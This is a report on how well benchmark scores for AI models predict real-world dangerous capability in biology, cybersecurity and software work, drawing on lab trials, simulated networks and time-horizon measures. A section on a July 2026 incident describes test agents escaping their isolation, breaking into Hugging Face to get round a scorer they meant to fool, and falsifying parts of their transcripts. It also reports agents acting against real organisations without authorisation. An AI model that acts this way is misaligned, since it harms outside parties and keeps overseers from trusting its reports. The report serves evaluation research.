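Drug developers use surrogates in a similar way. Fleming and DeMets accept them in early trials to decide whether a drug is promising enough to justify a large trial of the true outcome. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) proposes similar staged testing for medical language models.

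If low-scoring models never reach the final stage of testing, evaluators can't find out whether the earlier stages missed a dangerous one. Schultzberg describes the same problem at companies that release changes on test scores alone. The score can stop predicting the outcome without anyone noticing, because nobody measures the outcome any more. He recommends running full experiments on a random sample of the cases that would otherwise be decided by the score. For dangerous competence, that would mean occasionally running an uplift trial on a model that had scored well below the level of concern in the earlier tests.

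## Biology: test scores against trials in the laboratory

Researchers have come closer in biology than in any other field to checking test scores against outcomes. AI companies have given their models many written biology tests, and in 2025 a randomised trial measured how much the leading models of the time helped novices in a real laboratory. Models helped novices far more with written questions than with laboratory work.

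### What the tests ask

Ho and Berg reviewed how eight AI companies were testing their models for biological risk in June 2025. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The table shows the three most common public sets, along with ABC-Bench, a newer test that Anthropic and OpenAI also use.

| Test | What it asks | What it stands in for |
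|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biology part) | 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge | Knowing facts an attacker might need |
| LAB-Bench | Multiple-choice questions on figures, protocols and DNA sequences | Being a useful research assistant |
| Virology Capabilities Test | What went wrong in a virology experiment, often with a picture | Advising somebody whose experiment has failed |
| ABC-Bench | Designing DNA fragments, evading the screening of DNA orders, programming a laboratory robot | Carrying out steps of the work |

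Ho and Berg consider the virology test much more informative about danger than WMDP or LAB-Bench. The virology questions were meant to have answers that are not on the internet, and many depend on practical know-how. WMDP's questions often resemble a science quiz, perhaps because WMDP was designed to help developers remove hazardous knowledge from models. In one part of LAB-Bench, models have to find errors that were put into published protocols, but anybody doing the work could look up the correct version.

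The scores are also hard to compare because the tests use different formats. Each question on the virology test has four to ten statements, and the answerer must judge all of them correctly. Guessing therefore has at most a 1 in 16 chance of success, compared with 1 in 4 on an ordinary question with four options.

By mid-2025, models had largely saturated WMDP and LAB-Bench. The virology test is not saturated, since the best models get only about half of it right, but that is more than twice the score of virologists answering questions from their own specialities. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory to tests of this kind in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for the research institute RAND. Many tasks no longer distinguished between models, but a group of harder ones still did, and recent models had improved most on difficult tasks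 thought to be relevant to real-world risk. That relevance remains theoretical until somebody compares scores on those tasks with laboratory results.

On ABC-Bench, a model uses software tools and a program checks its output. *ABC-Bench* compares eight models with experts who had a doctorate or equivalent experience. The experts averaged 33% on designing fragments, 22% on evading screening and 20% on programming the robot. Over ten runs, Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly on fragment design, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored perfectly on the robot task. These scores exclude refusals, and Opus 4.6 refused more than half of the fragment design problems. Models did worst at evading screening, for which there is no published method, and Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused that task every time.

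A model that outscores these experts may still be a worse adviser. Only 9 to 13 experts completed each ABC-Bench task. They were paid 200 dollars and had up to five hours, and some of their mistakes were programming errors. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and, unlike at work, couldn't consult colleagues.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer) examines whether people with little biology experience can get correct answers from models. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models included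 o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

Across all the tasks, access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study describes this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5, from about 5% to just over 17%.

| Test | Novices with internet only | Novices with models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
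| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| ABC-Bench, fragment design | 16.7% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Long-form virology, a set of long design problems, was the only one of eight benchmarks on which models did not improve participants' scores. The researchers gave every participant the scientific paper behind the method but did not give it to the models, so the task was mainly to interpret the paper, and models had less to add. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions. This result is therefore poor evidence that models can't help novices with long virology problems.

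The gains on written questions come from only ten people, so they depend heavily on how well those ten used the models. Others might do better, because the models often scored higher alone than with a novice. On LAB-Bench, for example, a model alone got 60.5% and novices with models got 42.2%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which suggests that some of them were rejecting correct answers. People with models also trusted wrong answers, and were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely confident. Such mistakes matter more in a laboratory, where they can waste days of work, than on a written test.

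### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether models help novices in a laboratory. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The models ran without the companies' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests.

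The five tasks together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they involved no dangerous pathogen. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. They could not ask anybody for help, online or in person. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completion of three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

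| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

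Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with models and five without. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

### What nine completions can show

With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Three more successes in the model group would have moved the ratio from 0.79 to 1.38. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The interval for the core sequence includes both a large drop in completions and more than a doubling.

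The researchers had expected far more people to finish. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the sequence, and chose a trial size that would give them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. In a separate survey, subject experts and forecasters with strong records predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group.

The comparison between the groups is inconclusive, but the prediction for the model group was clearly wrong. If 27% of such novices could complete the sequence with a model, the chance that four or fewer of 77 would succeed would be about one in a million. The result suggests a true rate between 2% and 13% under the trial's conditions. This low rate is the trial's most solid finding, and it is reassuring about what novices could do in eight weeks with the models of mid-2025.

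Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks at once, allowing for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. They estimated that the success rate on a "typical" task is 1.42 times as high with AI models as without them (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the models help. They added this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Still, it suggests that a fivefold improvement, which Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of a worrying effect, is unlikely for tasks like these, though it doesn't rule out a doubling.

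That upper limit might not hold for harder tasks. Doubling the odds of success raises a 55% success rate to 71%, a ratio of 1.3, but it raises a 5% success rate to 9.5%, a ratio of 1.9. An estimate based partly on easy tasks such as micropipetting could therefore understate the ratio for a task that hardly anyone can do unaided.

People with models also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues recorded 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the other group reached the step. These 21 comparisons largely repeat one another, because everyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the fourth, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. When the analysis accounts for the order of the steps, the estimated probability that models helped is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

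The clearest gain was in cell culture, where the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models completed cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without ($p = 0.025$). But this was one of several comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for multiple testing.

### Why the help did not carry over

The computer study and the laboratory trial used many of the same models. Novices at a computer were about 3.5 times as accurate with models as without them (interval roughly 2.4 to 5.3, if unaided accuracy is 5%). In the laboratory, success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with models (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The two intervals barely overlap, and although differences in participants and tasks could explain part of the gap, it is too large to assume that a gain on written questions means an equal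 gain in the laboratory.

Sceptics of AI-enabled bioweapons argue that laboratory work depends on physical skill that people learn only through practice. Ho and Berg call this somatic tacit knowledge and accept that written tests don't measure it. But they doubt that it is the main obstacle, because expert virologists don't seem to rank it far above other obstacles.

The trial supports the sceptics' conclusion better than their explanation. Cell culture requires sterile technique and the ability to recognise healthy cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, yet 55% of the novices managed it with only the internet. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so videos may teach much of this skill. Fewer than one in five managed molecular cloning, although the researchers had assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would. In that task, participants needed the models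 to analyse DNA sequences and recommend materials, and the models often got these wrong. Participants with models made their first request for materials sooner, but they did not request the right materials any sooner.

At least part of the failure in cloning was therefore intellectual, and computer-based tests can measure that part. If newer models make fewer such mistakes, as the scores on fragment design suggest, the trial may understate how much those models would help. It is hard to guess by how much, since a novice who gets past one obstacle may fail at the next.

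Novices may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of the model group never uploaded a picture, although the models could have commented on photographs of their cells. The model group's belief that the models were helping fell between the second week and the eighth, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped. People who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture. Extra use may still have helped, because participants chose how much to use the models, and those in difficulty may have asked more questions.

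### Two smaller laboratory checks

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had similarly ambiguous results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes ten employees with no laboratory experience who tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT o1 succeeded, as did one of the five with only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about a quarter of the time. The paper gives totals of four and three after a second attempt, but it mentions only one additional success in the internet group, which would bring that group's total to two. Experts helped participants who got stuck, so the study does not measure what either group could do alone.

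The pilot is more useful for its advice to choose a task that few or no people can complete without a model, because an easier task leaves little room for improvement. The Active Site trial had the opposite problem, with a task so hard that few people completed it even with a model. The pilot's other suggestion, which would help with both problems, is to divide the work into independent segments and let everybody attempt each one, including people who failed the one before. In the Active Site trial, participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production.

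ABC-Bench tested whether success on its robot task carried over to a real machine. o4-mini-high, a model from 2025, wrote programs for a laboratory robot to join pieces of harmless DNA. All three experiments produced the intended DNA. A person set up the equipment, described the starting materials and passed error messages back to the model, but did not correct its programs.

Three successes are too few to establish a success rate. A method that works 40% of the time would succeed three times in a row about 6% of the time. Still, the model did better on the real robot than in the computer test. The researchers suspect that the model often failed to check its work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory it received every error message until its program ran. The test therefore probably understated what the model could do with ordinary feedback. A robot also does some of the manual work,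 so the need for manual skill may become less of an obstacle for attackers who can get access to one.

### What tests are good for

SecureBio accepts that laboratory trials are stronger evidence than tests of models, but argues that trials can't replace tests. It ranks evidence about biological risk in four tiers: theoretical arguments, tests of models, trials with people in a laboratory, and incidents or near misses. A test costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run on each new model. A trial large enough to be conclusive costs millions, and researchers might manage one a year. Waiting for an incident would be the most expensive, and even then it could be hard to tell whether the attacker would have succeeded without AI.

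SecureBio helped create the virology test and ABC-Bench, so it has an interest in defending such tests. But its argument about cost is sound, and it is frank about the tests' weaknesses. It also considers Active Site's trial the only one so far that is large enough.

The disagreement is partly about what the trial could show. The evidence supports Hong and colleagues' conclusion that there is a gap between benchmark results and real-world usefulness. But their trial compared people with and without access to a group of models, not better models with worse ones, so it can't show whether models with higher scores help novices more. A company would need to know that to use scores as a warning sign. A test could greatly overstate how much every model helps and still rank the models correctly.

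SecureBio proposes using "correlates of uplift" to look for a relationship between test scores and trial results. Researchers would search a trial's records for places where a model misled people, then write test questions about the same problems. The Active Site records would be a good start because they include chat logs and show which materials people requested. If a new model gave correct advice where earlier models had failed, there would be some reason to expect more people to succeed with its help. Only another trial could confirm this, but evaluators would know what to look for.

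Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. SecureBio reports that Active Site is planning further studies. For now, the only large trial covers models more than a year old.

Companies could fill some of the gap by publishing more about their own trials. Ho and Berg discuss one in which Anthropic measured how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk seemed to be five times that, or 125%. That might make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic did not publish the scale or the marking scheme. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed marking scheme could help an attacker, but the range of possible scores would hardly help one.

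Ho and Berg conclude that the evidence available in mid-2025 neither showed that models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons nor ruled it out. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to Claude Opus 4. Results from the Active Site trial have since made large effects from models of that generation seem less likely. For later models, the case for caution depends mainly on test scores, which have continued to rise.

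### Whether novices are the right people to test

Even a conclusive result about novices might not settle whether a model is dangerous. SecureBio expects that the first people to misuse AI for a biological attack will be those who could almost have carried one out without it. Such people can spot a wrong answer and know what to ask next. If they benefit from a better model before novices do, trials with novices will give a late warning.

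The argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose that 100 novices and one trained biologist each attempt an attack, and that a model doubles everyone's chance of success, from 0.1% to 0.2% for each novice and from 10% to 20% for the biologist. The expected number of successful attacks rises by 0.1 in both cases. Which group matters more depends on how many people in each would try and how much a model helps them, and neither is known.

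The Active Site trial provides little evidence about trained people. Hong and colleagues found no sign that the models' effect varied with biology experience, but nearly all the participants had very little. In Anthropic's trials, biologists with doctorates did better with a model than with only the internet. Those trials involved written plans, though, so like the tests, they don't show whether participants could do the work in a laboratory. Trained biologists may be better than novices at carrying out a plan, because they already know how to do much of the physical work.

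A laboratory trial would be harder to run with trained biologists than with novices. Trained biologists are expensive to recruit, and they differ so much in skill that two small groups could easily be unequal from the start. Researchers could reduce the effect of these differences by having each biologist do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, in random order. They would then compare each person's two results, as in the written part of the computer study, and could detect the same effect with a much smaller trial. The two tasks would have to be equally hard, and different enough that doing the first did not teach people how to do the second.

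## Cybersecurity: test scores against simulated and real networks

A model can carry out a cyberattack by itself, whereas its advice on biology does harm only if somebody can use it in a laboratory. Evaluators can therefore test a model's hacking directly by letting it attack a practice network, without assuming that a person could succeed with its advice. They still have to judge whether a model that breaks into a practice network could break into a real one.

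### From written questions to live systems

Tests of hacking differ mainly in how much of a real attack they include.

| Proxy | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Question set, such as the cybersecurity part of WMDP | Knowledge of weaknesses and attacks | Doing anything with that knowledge |
| Hacking puzzle | Breaking one system, with proof of success | Choosing a target and linking many steps |
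| Simulated network | A long series of steps across many machines | Usually, defenders who respond and any cost of being noticed |
| Live system | Real defenders, users and clutter | Controlled conditions and, usually, a count of attempts |

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its challenges at four levels, from tasks for technical non-experts to those for experts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. On the easier apprentice tasks, it completed more than 85%, about the same as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to the trade publication UC Today.

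Tests built on publicly known software flaws may also reward memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one such test, ExploitBench, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so memory may not explain the whole drop.

FrontierCyber's challenges use real software and hardware, but no organisation is defending them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had success rates of 14% on easy challenges, 15% on medium ones and 17% on hard ones, while Astra's were 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". Sol did about equally well at the three lower levels, and Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so human ratings of difficulty seem a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for a model.

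### AISI's 32-step network

AISI's range (simulated network) "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. It has a 32-step route to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

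Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts, which the older Opus 4.6 never did. Those three attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6, so Mythos Preview's higher average comes mostly from the three completions.

The share of attempts completed can also rise much faster than the average number of steps completed. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at every step and one failure ends the attempt. With a 95% chance per step, it averages 15 steps and finishes 19% of attempts. With a 98% chance, it averages 23 steps and finishes 52%. An attacker who needs control of the whole network cares about completed attempts, while the average is more useful for comparing models that never finish.

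Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. The 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for 3 successes out of 10, and 26% to 88% for 6 out of 10. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the later one would do at least this much better about 18% of the time. Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts, but its true success rate could be as high as 31%.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks. The two models also succeeded equally often on this cyber range, which is consistent with the sceptics' point, but with so few attempts their true success rates could differ by 40 percentage points.

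"Cooling Tower", a range that includes industrial equipment, provides better evidence that the later version improved. The later version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. However, nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

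### A network with no planted route

AISI's next major range, Zero Energy, took five months to build and has stronger protections, including automatic security software. AISI planted no route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both Astra models took control in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

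Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate above about 74% under the test's conditions (the lower end of a 95% interval). The range went from unsolved to saturated in one generation of models, but the two Astra models still differ in time and cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

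Speed would matter more if defenders responded. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance of catching the intruder in each hour. An attack lasting 42.6 hours would go undetected about 1% of the time, and one lasting 15.4 hours about 20% of the time. Zero Energy had no such team, so its results can't show how much the models would slow down to avoid alarms, or whether they would still succeed if they did.

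Other features made the range easier than AISI intended. A set-up error gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though no passwords. One group of Windows protections was switched off. The network was small and kept everything on its own premises, whereas most organisations use cloud services.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right about networks like this one, where better tools or a human partner could let the models do more. But the models might do worse against a real company, because the set-up error and the missing security team made their task easier.

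Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the range, makes a similar distinction. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he says the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also notes that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. Help Net Security reports that he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided. These views are compatible because many organisations have neither Zero Energy's protections nor a good security team.

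### Cyber time horizons

AISI measures the speed of progress on its narrow tasks because two ranges were too few to show a trend. Like METR, it calculates time horizons, in this case at an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which multiplies it by 2.8 in a year. By February 2026, AISI had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which multiplies it by 5.9 in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI considers it unclear whether they began a faster trend or were a single jump.

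The 4.7-month doubling time doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out each in turn gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. If every estimate of how long the tasks take humans were double the true time, correcting them would halve all the horizons but leave the doubling time unchanged. If only the estimates for the longest tasks were too long, progress would look faster than it was, which is a real possibility because AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more and few human timings for them.

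The suite is also too easy for the newest models. Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of them. AISI gets a finite horizon only by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the limit on its ranges. This keeps models comparable, but the horizon then underestimates what an attacker with more money could achieve.

Other studies give similar doubling times. AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research tested ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. All three use similar methods, so they could share the same faults.

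### How far behind open models are

Defenders also want to know how soon anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures this delay by finding the earlier closed model that each open model matches. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the ranges, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

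The choice of proxy made a bigger difference for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It matched Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks but did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the cyber range "The Last Ones". It may have lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan, but the number of steps it completed isn't enough to tell which. AISI gives ranges less weight because it has few of them.

AISI warns that readers can't infer the gaps in other abilities from these. A developer that concentrates on programming could produce an open model that is four months behind at hacking and much further behind at virology. The gap in cybersecurity may also change. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, which assumes that they will keep up after the large jumps of 2026. The open models in AISI's comparison had at best caught up with February's leading models, and AISI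 cautions that the comparison doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the later jumps.

### The July intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cyber test carried out a real attack, which is the outcome such tests stand in for. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models exploit software flaws to retrieve flags. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model was responsible for most of the activity, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

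According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

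Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it.

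No one could have learned any of this from the ExploitGym total. Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out flags without solving the tasks. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, and attacked Hugging Face partly to get round that check. The intrusion added nothing to the score. The scorer accepted any correct flag, so a stolen one would have counted the same as one obtained by solving the task.

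ExploitGym was also not designed to measure what several hundred agents can do together. METR found that the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A test of isolated agents would understate that ability even if it scored each one accurately.

Faulty tasks also contributed to the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. If all 198 are impossible, a model can score at most 78% without cheating.

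The transcripts were far more informative than the score, but they have limits too. The agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. METR also had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

### What an incident can establish

The July intrusion, though a single case, shows that AI agents can break into real networks under some conditions. The conditions here were favourable because the model was very persistent, it had a great deal of computing power, and other people had left passwords exposed on the internet. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion within five days of its start, so it isn't evidence that the agents could stay hidden for long.

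To estimate how often such attacks succeed, investigators would need to know how many organisations such agents had tried to enter, including those that kept them out. The 700 agents that joined this attack were about 58% of those on the message board, but only 3.5% of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000. Neither figure is the chance that an attack succeeds, because the 700 agents shared their discoveries and took part in a single intrusion.

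AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one security challenge, carried out with several models in the summer of 2026. In 10 of those runs (8%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%), an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. This rate measures the agents' tendency to go beyond their task, not how often they could succeed in an attack. It also combines several models that may have behaved very differently.

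Attacks by people are even harder to interpret. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. To estimate uplift from them, researchers would need to know whether the attackers could have succeeded without AI, and how many others tried with it and failed. AISI's range results don't provide an estimate of uplift either, because AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

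### Test conditions and public use

OpenAI stresses that its test conditions differed from public use, because the main model was a prototype it never planned to release and the agents ran without the safeguards in its products. It believes those safeguards would have identified the activity as unsafe. AISI also disabled the Astra models' cyber safeguards before testing them on Zero Energy. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

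This is a good reason not to treat a range result as a measure of the risk from a public chatbot. But a 91.5% refusal rate is a weaker barrier than it seems. If each rewording of a request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten rewordings would succeed 59% of the time. OpenAI also monitors accounts and refuses more requests from users it considers high-risk, so an attacker who keeps trying may get less help.

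Safeguards also work only while the developer controls access, so tests with safeguards off are the relevant evidence about the risk from stolen weights and from open models that reach the same capability. The risk from the public product is better judged with safeguards on.

The incidents have also changed how evaluators test. AISI had given agents internet access because real attackers have it. After its own incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, then resumed most of its testing at the end of September with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It ran Zero Energy with internet access turned off, which protected outsiders but left the models without information and tools that a real attacker could use.

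## Software and paid work: test scores against field results

Many programmers now work with AI models, so evaluators can compare coding scores with the software that people and models produce, rather than with a safe stand-in, as they must in biology. Gains in real work have mostly been smaller than you would expect from coding scores, and researchers disagree about why.

### How METR computes a time horizon

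The time horizon turns a coding score into a length of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark. The calculation has three steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4).
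2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.

The curve is the one used in item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6:

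| Human time for the task | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon is therefore 48 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. That ratio is typical of the models in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure.

Both horizons come from the same curve, which $h$ and $\beta$ determine, so they are not independent measurements. If a new model did better on very long tasks, $h$ might rise to eight hours while $\beta$ fell to 0.4. Its 80% horizon would then be 43 minutes, slightly shorter than the old model's, even if it did as well on short tasks.

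A four-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes people. People often misread it as the time a model can work alone, but models usually finish in a fraction of the human time. A model with this horizon may also be much more or less than 50% likely to succeed on a particular four-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

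### What METR says the horizon can't show

METR acknowledges that it has little data on long tasks. In January 2026, it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new suite, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

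The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It later corrected a calculation error that affected these estimates, and it now treats any horizon above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which depended on how METR counted cheating, were a further sign that the suite was becoming less reliable.

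In a note on limitations, METR (2026) warns against applying the figure outside software. Time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. Epoch AI cites a more extreme example from Tamay Besiroglu: if evaluators had tested chess instead, computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days.

METR's human times come from testers who, like the models, don't know the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the code may need much less time. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. Even within METR's suite, models did worse on "messier" tasks.

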